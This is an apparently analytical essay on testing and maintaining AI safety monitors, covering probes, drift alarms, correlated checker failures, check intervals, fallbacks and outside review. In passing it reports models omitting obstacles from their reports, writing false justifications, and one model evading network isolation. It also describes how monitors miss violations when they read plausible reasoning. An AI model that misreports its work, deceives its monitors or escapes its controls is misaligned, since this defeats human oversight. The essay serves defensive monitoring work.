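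Moving the material to a fresh conversation largely avoids the leniency. But if the monitor then reads the output without seeing its earlier verdict, it is just repeating the original query and will make any stable mistake again.

Follow-up questions are more useful when they produce new evidence. In a preliminary experiment in *Monitoring Monitorability*, researchers questioned the monitored system about what it had done and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the system's answers. This substantially improved monitoring in many of their test environments. This method may work less well with newer systems. OpenAI found, as quoted by thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

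### Reading errors from the monitor's internal state

Sandoval and Topcu make the best case so far that a monitor's own signals can reveal its mistakes. Their method, Regime-Conditional Verification, uses the monitor's activations. A safety classifier is usually a fine-tuned language model, so its activations can contain information about a text that its verdict doesn't use. A probe trained on labelled examples of the deployer's policy can use that information to estimate the chance that the verdict is wrong.

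The method uses one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. A wrong "safe" verdict means the classifier missed a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict means it blocked something acceptable. The signs of these two mistakes may differ, and a single linear probe has only one set of weights to detect both. Two probes agreed with the policy labels more often than one probe did in all 60 comparisons, which covered three classifiers and two datasets with ten runs of each combination.

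If a probe estimates a less than 50% chance that a verdict is correct, the software reverses the verdict. With Llama-Guard-3 on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, this raised agreement with the policy labels from 86.4% to 92.6%. It caught 70% of the violations that the classifier had passed, but also raised the share of acceptable items blocked from 4.9% to 8.0%. Across all six combinations of classifier and dataset, it caught between 29% and 81% of the missed violations.

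The classifier's score lacks much of that information. When Sandoval and Topcu gave the probes only Llama-Guard-3's confidence score, the probes caught 22% of the missed violations instead of 70%. The classifier had passed many of these violations with high confidence, so the score was a weak sign of a mistake. This also limits deployers that rent a classifier from a provider, because they usually see the score at most.

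The probes also learn any mistakes in their labels, which here came from an LLM judge. On the second dataset, WildGuardMix, the corrections raised WildGuard's agreement with that judge from 93.2% to 94.5% but lowered its agreement with the dataset's human labels from 98.7% to 95.7%. The 98.7% may be too high because WildGuard had trained on some of this data. Still, a deployer who checked only the judge's labels would have seen an improvement.

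### An alarm without labels

The probes can also raise an alarm without new labels. If their estimates are calibrated, the average estimated chance of error among "safe" verdicts equals the share of those verdicts that are wrong. In the running example, the monitor passes 98,911 outputs a day, so calibrated estimates averaging 0.01% would mean about 10 misses a day.

The alarm uses counts rather than averages. For each type of verdict, the software counts how many outputs have an estimated chance of a correct verdict below 95%, and how many have one below 50%. It compares these counts with the rates in 2,000 items of normal traffic and adds up the evidence much as a CUSUM chart does.

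To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu simulated ten attack campaigns against Llama-Guard-3. Each campaign used a category of harmful material that they had kept out of the probes' training data, mixed with some harmless items. The campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They ran each campaign ten times, and the alarm went off in all 100 runs. At the median, it went off when the campaign made up 11.5% of traffic, after about 7,300 items, some 420 of which belonged to the campaign.

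That is a good result for large campaigns, but 11.5% of the running example's traffic would be 11,500 outputs a day, while all its violations make up 0.1%. A slower campaign might trigger the alarm at a lower share of traffic because the evidence would have longer to build up. The experiment doesn't show whether the alarm would ever respond to an extra 100 violations a day.

False alarms also occurred in 14 of 90 runs on normal traffic. Each run covered 19,000 items, which the system in the running example would produce in under five hours. A deployer with that much traffic would need stricter thresholds, which would delay detection.

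A much simpler check, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the classifier's recent scores with earlier ones, did nearly as well without any probes. It also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median attack rate of 0.134 compared with 0.115 with probes, and raised no false alarms. Each campaign introduced a new subject, which probably made the change easy to see in the scores. The clearest benefit of reading the internal state is therefore in correcting individual verdicts rather than detecting these campaigns.

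### What the repairs cost

After an alarm, the deployer labels a sample of traffic and retrains the probes, but not the classifier. The tests allowed up to four attempts at this repair, each using 300 new labels. A separate set of 300 labelled items was used to decide whether to accept the result. The repaired monitor passed if its recall was no more than 5 percentage points below its level before the campaign and its rate of wrongful blocks was no more than 5 points above its level before the campaign.

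By that standard, repair succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt. A typical episode took 600 labels, and the maximum was 1,500. When Sandoval and Topcu let the repair use all the available labelled data, it succeeded in 87 episodes, and the other 13 never passed. If repair fails, the method fine-tunes the classifier itself as a last resort.

"Repaired" slightly overstates what happened in some of these episodes. Of the 79 accepted episodes, recall improved in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. In many cases, the new labels mainly showed that the monitor was still within tolerance. Even that is uncertain for a single episode, because recall measured on 300 items had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the tolerance.

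The probes also need labels before they can be used. Training and calibrating them on PKU-SafeRLHF took about 13,100 labelled items. The alarm needs no new labels from day to day, but only because the probes were already trained on labelled items to predict which verdicts tend to be wrong.

Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the alarm can miss changes in accuracy that leave the event counts unchanged. This may have happened in their tests. They ran five simulated deployments in which one campaign followed another, and after each repair the software added the campaign to its baseline of normal traffic. In two deployments, a later campaign did not set off the alarm. By then, attack material made up 54% of the baseline in one deployment and 43% in the other. Because there was no alarm, there was no audit, which left no labels for checking whether the last campaign had done any harm.

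### Why unlabelled outputs cannot establish accuracy

This problem is general, and a better probe would not remove it. Suppose that 50 outputs a day offering "blue tickets" replace 50 harmless ones, and the monitor passes them as it passed the old ones. In world A, the new outputs advertise a concert. In world B, "blue tickets" is slang for a banned drug, and every output offering them is a violation.

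| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs read | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Text, scores and activations | Identical | Identical |
| Flags | 1,089 | 1,089 |
| Violations | 100 | 150 |
| Violations caught | 90 | 90 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |

Suppose a new slang term could be either harmful or harmless, and the monitor's text, scores and activations would be identical in both cases. Any calibration estimate based only on those data would also be identical, so it must be wrong in at least one case. This applies even to a probe trained on labeled data if the latest labels predate the slang. A policy change can cause the same problem without new slang, because it changes which outputs count as violations without changing the outputs themselves.

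Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume complete knowledge of the old labelled data and of the new data without labels. An arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data can then be determined if and only if the available information and assumptions allow just one possible *p*(*y* | *x*) for that data, where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that an output *x* has the correct label *y*. Working out a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data is therefore as hard as working out the best possible classifier for that data.

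An assumption about the kind of change can be enough for a monitor to detect its own drift, but the conclusion then depends on that assumption. Suppose the monitor's daily flags rise from 1,089 to 1,979.

- Under label shift, the proportion of violations has changed, but violations and acceptable outputs each look the same as before. Recall is still 90% and the false-positive rate is still 1%. The system must then be producing 1,100 violations a day, of which the monitor misses 110.
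- Under covariate shift, the mix of outputs has changed, but outputs of any given kind are violations as often as before. If a flagged output is still a real violation 8.3% of the time, and a passed one is still a miss about 0.01% of the time, there are about 174 violations, of which the monitor misses 10.

The flag counts are the same in both cases. Garg and colleagues give a similar example, in which a method that is right under one of these assumptions is always wrong under the other.

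Average Thresholded Confidence is a practical method for estimating a classifier's accuracy on new data. It uses old labelled data to find a confidence threshold such that the share of items above it equals the classifier's accuracy. It then predicts accuracy on new data from the share of new items above the same threshold. On a range of image and language benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. The method is useful because many real changes that make a classifier less accurate also make it less confident, but it must fail for some kinds of change.

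Sandoval and Topcu adapted this method as an alarm, and it went off in all 90 runs on normal traffic. The share of low-confidence items had risen from 6.1% when they set the alarm to 7.3% in the later traffic, though no campaign had started. A small, harmless shift in confidence can therefore set off the alarm. This result doesn't show that the method is bad at estimating accuracy, which is its intended use.

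To tell world A from world B, the deployer needs information from outside the monitor, such as an audit of passed outputs by human reviewers who know the slang. Another model might also provide this information, but only if its training covered the slang that the monitor's training left out.

### When two checkers miss the same violations

Suppose that the monitor and a second checker each miss 10% of violations. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. In between, the joint miss rate depends on the correlation ρ between their misses:

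share missed by both = 0.10 × 0.10 + ρ × 0.10 × 0.90

For 100 violations, this gives:

| | Independent (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | Identical mistakes (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by both | 81 | 85.5 | 90 |
| Caught by only one | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Missed by both | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Total estimated from the overlap | 100 | 94.7 | 90 |

The last row applies a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is the product of the two catches divided by the number of animals caught both times. With independent checkers this is 90 × 90 / 81, which gives the true total of 100 violations. With identical mistakes it is 90 × 90 / 90, or 90, so both checkers appear to have perfect recall.

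When the checkers agree, they may therefore both be wrong, whereas a disagreement means that at least one is wrong. The deployer can measure ρ on a reference set, where the labels show which violations both models missed, but ρ may be higher for kinds of violation that the set does not contain.

### Another model of the same family

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and sometimes an ancestor, so they are likely to share mistakes. Khullar and colleagues cite work by Spiliopoulou and others that found that judges prefer outputs from models with an architecture similar to their own. Another study they cite, by Wataoka and others, suggests that this happens because judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them. A model's own text is predictable to it, and a close relative's text probably is too.

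According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested monitoring within a model family by having GPT-6.2 Astra monitor GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation that involved no real systems. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

Exame reports that OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records in this comparison nor a reason for the decline. If both percentages are simple proportions of the same set of records, the smallest set that fits the rounded figures is 37 records, with 7 misses in one condition and 19 in the other. Even with so few records, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the records were independent.

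The institute reasonably warned of correlated failures, since models of one family may have similar blind spots. But a shared blind spot alone doesn't explain these numbers, because the same monitor checked the same system in both conditions and only the reasoning was added. The reasoning might have contained a plausible excuse for each violation, which a related model may or may not be more likely to accept. The extra text might also have drawn attention away from the actions. Or the monitor might have become less likely to flag anything, in which case its false-positive rate, which Exame does not give, would have fallen as well.

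Repeating the test with a monitor from another developer would help separate these explanations. If that monitor also did worse with the reasoning, the model family would not be the main cause. But OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

The result is surprising because earlier research found the opposite. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI mostly used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the actions, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Many of the monitored systems were also OpenAI models, so reading the reasoning does not harm a monitor just because both models come from the same family. Reading the reasoning also helped with models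 from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

Those systems were older, however. The British test monitored GPT-6 Astra. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's model card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use that model's reasoning, and that monitoring with full context works significantly less well than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. This makes it plausible that the reasoning would help a monitor less, but it doesn't explain why a monitor would do worse with the reasoning than without it.

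A monitor that trusted a model's false justification for an answer would do worse than one that never saw it. Exame describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

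A deployer can run the monitor both ways and flag an output if either version does. In the British test, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations, the share that the better version missed alone. It would also raise the false-positive rate. Deployers should also retest the monitor whenever they change what it reads, since adding relevant information can evidently reduce recall.

### A model from another family

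Using another developer's model removes some of the shared mistakes, but probably not all. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports faults in judges that all came from one model family, and says its results can't show whether the cause is that family or language-model judges in general. It lists repeating one of its main results with other families as the most valuable follow-up. It also cites research on other families that found biases in the same direction, which suggests that some of these faults are common to all of them.

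*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) cites findings that real-world classifiers are very similar to one another. A better classifier is mostly right wherever a weaker one is right, and on some other items too. If this also holds for monitors, a weaker checker misses nearly everything the monitor misses. For example, if the monitor misses 10 violations and the checker misses those 10 and 10 others, the checker catches none of the monitor's misses, even if different companies built the two.

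A checker like this can also make a better monitor look worse. Suppose a judge from another family supplies the reference labels and recognises 80 of 100 violations, without false alarms. Monitor A catches exactly those 80. Monitor B catches those 80 and 10 more. By the judge's labels, monitor A is perfect and monitor B has raised 10 false alarms. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no classification, if every classifier in a set is right wherever the judge is right, the judge reverses their true ranking. In a more realistic test, they used Llama 3 70B to grade ten leading models on a collection of exam questions. The judge was right 79% of the time, but its ranking of the models was badly distorted.

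A judge that agrees with the truth on a share *r* of items can still misestimate an average by as much as 1 − *r*. In the running example, where the true violation rate is 0.1%, a judge that is right on 99% of outputs could be off by one percentage point, which is ten times the true rate.

### How many labels a weak judge can save

A small number of human labels can correct a judge's bias, as in prediction-powered inference. Dorner and colleagues study how many labels this correction can save when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. This is common for monitors, because developers often have to check a new system with older or cheaper models.

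Let *s* be the true result for an output (1 if it is acceptable, 0 if not) and let *s̃* be the judge's verdict. If ρ is now the correlation between *s* and *s̃*, no unbiased method that treats the outputs as a black box can make each human label worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many outputs the judge scores. The paper then shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's outputs are acceptable. Each label is then worth at most two. Suppose that a coding assistant is right 85% of the time and the judge is also right 85% of the time. If a deployer would need 1,000 human labels without the judge, it still needs at least 500 with it. In the experiments, savings of more than half were rare, and occurred only when the best available models judged much weaker ones.

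The limit is especially severe when violations are rare. In the running example, 99.9% of outputs are acceptable, so a judge has to be right more than 99.9% of the time to avoid it. The example's monitor is right on 98.99% of outputs. Its ρ² is about 0.07, so using its verdicts would save at most about 7% of the labels, or 70 out of 1,000. A judge that recognised 95 of the 100 daily violations and wrongly flagged only 5 acceptable outputs would have a ρ² of about 0.90. Each human label could then provide as much information as about ten without the judge. But the deployer would need many human labels to establish that the judge was that accurate, and new ones after any change to the judge or the traffic.

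This limit applies to estimates of an average, such as the violation rate. A mediocre judge can still help people find individual misses. If it marks 100 of the outputs that the monitor passed in a day and 5 are real violations, reviewers find 5 misses by reading those 100. If they read a random sample of 100 passed outputs each day instead, they would find a miss about once in a hundred days.

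## How often to check, and what to do when a check fails

Checks require labels, computing power and reviewers' time, so a deployer cannot run all of them every day. How often to run them depends on how long a fault would otherwise stay hidden and how many violations the monitor would miss in that time.

### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose the deployer checks the monitor every *T* days, and a fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks. The next check is then *T*/2 days away on average. If each check detects the fault with probability *d*, detection takes 1/*d* checks on average. The fault therefore survives 1/*d* − 1 checks and lasts another *T* days for each one, which gives a mean time to detection of

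*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

In the running example, a monitor whose recall has halved misses 45 more violations a day than a healthy one. The table shows how many additional violations such a monitor misses, on average, before anyone detects the fault.

| Interval | Every check detects the fault (*d* = 1) | Each check has a 60% chance (*d* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 15 days, 675 extra misses | 35 days, 1,575 extra misses |
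| Weekly | 3.5 days, about 158 extra misses | 8.2 days, about 368 extra misses |

Weekly checks that often fail to detect the fault still do better than perfect monthly ones. But the fault keeps causing misses until somebody acts on the result. If people need five days to label a sample and agree on what it means, the delay adds 225 misses, more than the 158 that perfect weekly checks allow. In that case, faster labelling would prevent more misses than more frequent checks.

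The formula also assumes that every check has an independent chance of catching the fault. A *d* of 0.6 could instead mean that the check always catches 60% of faults and never catches the other 40%, perhaps because the reference set has no violations of the relevant kind. If a thorough yearly audit catches everything the weekly check cannot, the mean delay is 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 182.5, or about 75 days instead of 8. Daily checks would reduce it only to 73 days, while a quarterly audit would reduce it to about 20. Once a check runs every week, adding a different kind of check usually helps more than running the first one more often.

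### Frequent small tests and rare large ones

Suppose the deployer can collect 200 fresh violations every four weeks. It can test the monitor on 50 each week or on all 200 at once. Each weekly test has to use a significance level of 1.25% to keep the chance of a false alarm at about 5% per four weeks. Each test in the next table compares the monitor's recall with a baseline sample of the same size.

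| Fall in recall | 50 violations every week | 200 violations every four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 45% | Nearly always detected; 3.5 days, 158 extra misses | Nearly always detected; 14 days, 630 extra misses |
| 90% to 80% | 14% chance per test; 47 days, 470 extra misses | 81% chance per test; 21 days, 210 extra misses |

The small tests are much better than the large ones at catching a collapse, but much worse at catching a modest decline. A running total, such as a CUSUM chart or an e-process, avoids some of this trade-off because it carries evidence over from one week to the next. A deployer who doesn't use a running total can run a small test every week to catch collapses and a large one every month or quarter to catch gradual decline.

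### Checks after a change

Many faults begin with a change, and the deployer often knows its date in advance. A check before the change goes live can catch the fault before it causes any misses. Suppose 80% of serious faults come from planned changes, and a check before release catches 90% of those. Then 28% of serious faults reach live traffic. If perfect monthly checks catch the rest, the average number of misses per fault falls from 675 to 189.

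A change to the monitor's model or prompt calls for running the monitor on the whole reference set. A new version of the monitored system calls for testing the monitor on labelled outputs from that version, and a new policy calls for testing it on items relabelled under that policy.

New information about the monitored system can also justify a check. OpenAI warns that the evidence that gave confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had already required monitoring for training and evaluations that involved tools, and it then extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. Extensions like this send the monitor kinds of traffic that its earlier tests may not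 have covered.

Triggered checks cannot replace scheduled ones, because a provider may alter a hosted model without notice and users change their behaviour without asking anyone.

### Intervals in metrology and industrial safety

Laboratories face a similar problem in deciding how often to recalibrate their instruments. The usual guide is ILAC-G24/OIML D 10, from the international bodies for laboratory accreditation and legal metrology. GSO's *Guidelines for the determination of recalibration intervals of measuring equipment* (2025), the Gulf states' adoption of the current edition, is intended as guidance on methods for setting and reviewing intervals, and leaves the choice of interval to the laboratory.

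The previous edition, ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), starts with an initial interval and then gives several ways to revise it. In the "staircase" method, the laboratory extends the next interval if the instrument's error at calibration is well within the permitted limit, for example within 80% of it, and shortens the interval if the error is outside the limit. Another method uses control charts.

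A deployer could apply the staircase to a monitor with a baseline recall of 90% and a required recall of 85%. The permitted loss is 5 points, so a measured loss of up to 4 points would lengthen the interval between checks. This makes sense when traffic changes gradually but is dangerous when it changes suddenly, because a year of good results does not make a provider less likely to replace the model. A test on 200 violations also has a standard error of about 2 points, so the next interval would sometimes depend on chance.

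Industrial safety systems are a closer comparison in one respect, because their faults can stay hidden until an emergency. A fuel shutoff valve may sit unused for years without anyone noticing that it has stuck. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in plants such as refineries, requires periodic proof tests to reveal these faults. Engineers calculate the interval between tests from the highest acceptable probability that the system will fail when needed. The tests must cover the whole system, from the sensor to the valve, and engineers must review the interval as they gain experience with the system.

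The calculation works for monitors too. If a monitor develops two serious faults a year and the next check always detects them, monthly checks leave it faulty for about 30 days a year, or 8% of the time. A deployer that accepts only 2% needs weekly checks. Estimating how often faults occur is the hard part, because a deployer may have run its monitor for only a few months, whereas plant engineers have years of failure data for common types of valve.

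### The response to a failed check

A failed check should start a procedure that the deployer wrote beforehand:

1. Confirm the result.
2. Switch to a fallback.
3. Find the last check that the monitor passed.
4. Look back over the outputs that it has passed since then.
5. Repair or replace the monitor.
6. Test it on items that nobody used in the repair.
7. Record a new baseline.

The first step in confirming a failure is to rule out simple errors, such as a wrong label, a missing file or a test that ran with the wrong settings. A second test on fresh items then shows whether the result could be chance. If the monitor has not degraded, two independent tests at the 5% level will both fail only once in 400 times. But a pass on the second test does not cancel the first failure, because a test with 80% power passes a degraded monitor one time in five. It is better to estimate recall from the items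 in both tests combined.

After a failed check, the fallback should begin automatically at a set deadline, even if the evidence is still inconclusive. OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity behind a top-priority alert about its models unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule would suit failed monitor checks, though the deadline can usually be longer because labels take time to collect.

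Lamaakal and colleagues propose a statistical version of this rule. After signs of drift, their software requests labels for a small random sample of recent outputs and calculates

upper limit on the error rate = error rate in the sample + margin for sampling error

The margin shrinks as more labels arrive. While the upper limit on the error rate is at or below a chosen maximum, the system runs normally and makes only corrections that take few resources. If the limit is above the maximum, the system stops making unverified predictions, hands cases to people, and escalates to reverting or retraining the model. Waiting periods keep it from reverting or retraining too often. At a confidence level the deployer accepts, this fallback is triggered whenever the true error rate exceeds the maximum.

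This is a good design for the image classifiers in their tests, but the overall error rate is the wrong measure for a monitor of rare violations. When recall halves in the running example, the error rate rises only from 1.009% to 1.054%. Detecting that change reliably would take roughly 400,000 random labels. A deployer could apply the same rule to recall on planted cases, but would lose the guarantee for live traffic, because that guarantee depends on randomly sampling live traffic.

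### Choosing a fallback

If the monitor has just changed, the simplest fallback is its previous version. Otherwise, the deployer can send all traffic to a stronger judge that has passed its own test, at about eight times the cost if the prices in *Who Drifted* apply. That cost is a serious constraint for larger systems. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring already uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. A cheaper option is to switch off only the riskiest features, such as an agent's internet access.

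The last resort is to stop the monitored system. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on a Chinese technology site, describes OpenAI's "Control Room", which can stop further model outputs in research workloads within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects don't each need their own off switch. The article also reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model got around its network isolation in September. Few companies would accept such a long halt over a failed monitor check unless they had agreed to it in advance.

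A deployer can restart in stages. After the July incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its paused workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. A deployer whose monitor has failed on one category could likewise restore traffic in which that category rarely occurs.

### Looking back

When a monitor fails a check, every output it approved since the fault began is suspect. The fault may have begun before the last check the monitor passed, because that check could have missed it. If each check detects the fault with probability 0.6, there is a 60% chance that it began after the last passed check, a 24% chance that it began one interval earlier, and so on. To cover the start with 95% confidence, the deployer has to go back four intervals from the failed check, which is four months with monthly checks or four weeks with weekly ones.

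Version records can narrow down how far back to look. If the old prompt passes the current reference set and the new one fails, the look-back can start on the date of the edit.

In the example, a month's look-back covers about 2.97 million passed outputs, including 1,650 violations. Even a healthy monitor would have missed 300 of these. Running the strong judge on all the passed outputs would cost about $4,600. If it flagged 80% of the violations and 0.1% of the other outputs, people would have about 4,300 outputs to read, 1,320 of them real violations. At a minute each, that would take around 70 hours. Reviewers should start with the most dangerous categories and with cases where somebody can still limit the harm by cancelling a leaked password or warning the person whose data got out. The deployer also has to correct any violation rates it calculated from the faulty monitor's results.

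This requires the deployer to store outputs for at least the look-back period. More frequent checks shorten that period and so reduce how much private user data the deployer has to keep. If the monitored system is an agent with access to internal files, the deployer also needs to protect the records from the agent. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends tamper-proof storage for agent transcripts, such as accounts where nobody can alter a file once it is written.

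### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on the fault:

| Repair | When it works | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | All scores have shifted up or down, but violations still rank above acceptable outputs as well as before | The monitor has become worse at telling them apart |
| Refit the scores | The ranking is good, but the stated probabilities are wrong | The monitor misses violations because it ranks them too low |
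| Change the prompt | An LLM judge follows an old policy, or its prompt suits a different model | The model cannot recognise the violation, whatever the instructions |
| Retrain | There are new kinds of violation, or a new monitored system writes differently | The training labels follow the wrong policy |
| Revert | A recent change to the monitor caused the fault | The traffic, policy or monitored system has changed |

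Moving the threshold is the quickest of these and the easiest to misuse. If an acceptable output scores higher than a violation, no threshold can flag the violation without also flagging the acceptable output.

The cost of ignoring this can be large. Suppose that the scores of violations and of acceptable outputs each follow a bell curve of the same width. A healthy monitor catches 90% of violations when it flags 1% of acceptable outputs. In the degraded one, the curves have moved closer together, so it catches only 45% at the same false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold gives these results:

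| False-positive rate | False flags a day | Recall, healthy monitor | Recall, degraded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 90% | 45% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 97.5% | 71% |
| 10% | 9,990 | 99% | 82% |
| 17.9% | about 17,900 | 99.6% | 90% |

The degraded monitor can reach its old recall only with about 18 times as many false flags. That might be acceptable for a day or two as a fallback, but reviewers couldn't keep up with it for long. If every score had fallen by the same amount, a lower threshold would restore both 90% recall and the 1% false-positive rate. Shire and Kim's probes had this kind of fault, since their false-positive rates changed a lot while their AUROC hardly moved.

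Refitting the scores with one increasing function, as temperature scaling does, has the same limit because it keeps the outputs in the same order. Separate thresholds for different groups can do somewhat better. If the monitor gives lower scores to everything in one language, a lower threshold for that language corrects the ranking between languages, but not the ranking within a language.

When the ranking itself has deteriorated, the monitor needs a new prompt, new training data, a different model or, for activation probes, a refit on new labels.

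### Testing the repair

The violations found in the look-back are good retraining data, but the deployer should set some aside for the test, splitting them by family so that all variants of an attack are in either the training data or the test. The repaired monitor also has to pass tests on the old categories, because a repair for one kind of violation can make the monitor worse at detecting another.

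Trying several repairs on the same test makes it more likely that an inadequate one will pass. Suppose a repair must reach a measured recall of 85% on 200 violations, and the team tries five repairs, each with a true recall of 82%. Each has about a 16% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 57%. The team should choose among the candidates with one set of items and test the winner once on another.

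A repaired monitor needs its own complete baseline record, just as a new monitor would, and any running alarm has to restart from that baseline. The next few checks should come sooner than usual because nobody yet knows how the repaired monitor behaves in live use.

### Who should check

The team that built the monitor is well placed to run the frequent automatic tests, but a separate group should judge the results. The team chose the categories and wrote the prompt, so it may overlook the same kinds of violation when it judges the monitor. It also has a reason to pass the monitor, because it has to do the extra work if the monitor fails. The separate group should also keep the reference set, draw the audit sample, plant the cases and have the authority to order the fallback. Any model this group uses should come from a different family from the monitor and the monitored system, since related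 models may miss the same violations.

A separate group inside the company has distance from the engineers, but it still answers to the management of the organisation that wants to release the model. OpenAI, for example, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

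Outside reviewers can provide that distance. In a pilot review published on 22 October 2026, METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring, but they had not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

In November, OpenAI announced a larger programme with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess both alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

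The terms limit how independent these assessments can be. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual researchers and can choose which staff they speak to. It can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

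Some of these restrictions matter more than others when checking a monitor. Reviewers can measure recall without reading Slack, but they can't measure it properly if the company selects the outputs they see. Access to staff also matters, because reviewers often learn from them that some traffic bypasses the monitor. So does the right to publish, because a company that must approve a report could delay or soften a bad result. METR (2026) states that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post.

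Time is another constraint. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Reviewers who rely on agents need to test them too, and should avoid agents built on the models under review.

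### Safety cases and the law

A safety case makes passing these checks a condition for running a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases, an idea from safety-critical industries, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A monitor's safety case might include the claims that the monitor reads all of a workload's outputs, catches at least 85% of violations and gets serious alerts to a person within 30 minutes. Each claim would need its own evidence, such as a count of outputs, a reference test and the response times for planted cases.

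Help Net Security reports that OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and to terminate automatically any workload that falls short. This is a strong rule on paper because missing evidence would stop the work instead of being left for later. But the rule can catch drift only if the evidence expires. A test from March is weak evidence about a monitor whose model changed in June, so each claim should lapse when a scheduled check is overdue or one of the triggering changes occurs.

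OpenAI is also cautious about how rigorous safety cases can be. The Indian Express quotes the company calling them "an aspirational north star" and expressing doubts about matching the standards of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines OpenAI published in September cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

The law requires much less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Neither law sets a minimum recall for monitors or a maximum time between tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's account of how its practices meet the rules in both places, says risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle"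 and can draw on monitoring after release.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes independent checks of safety controls, but it is voluntary. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its November programme.
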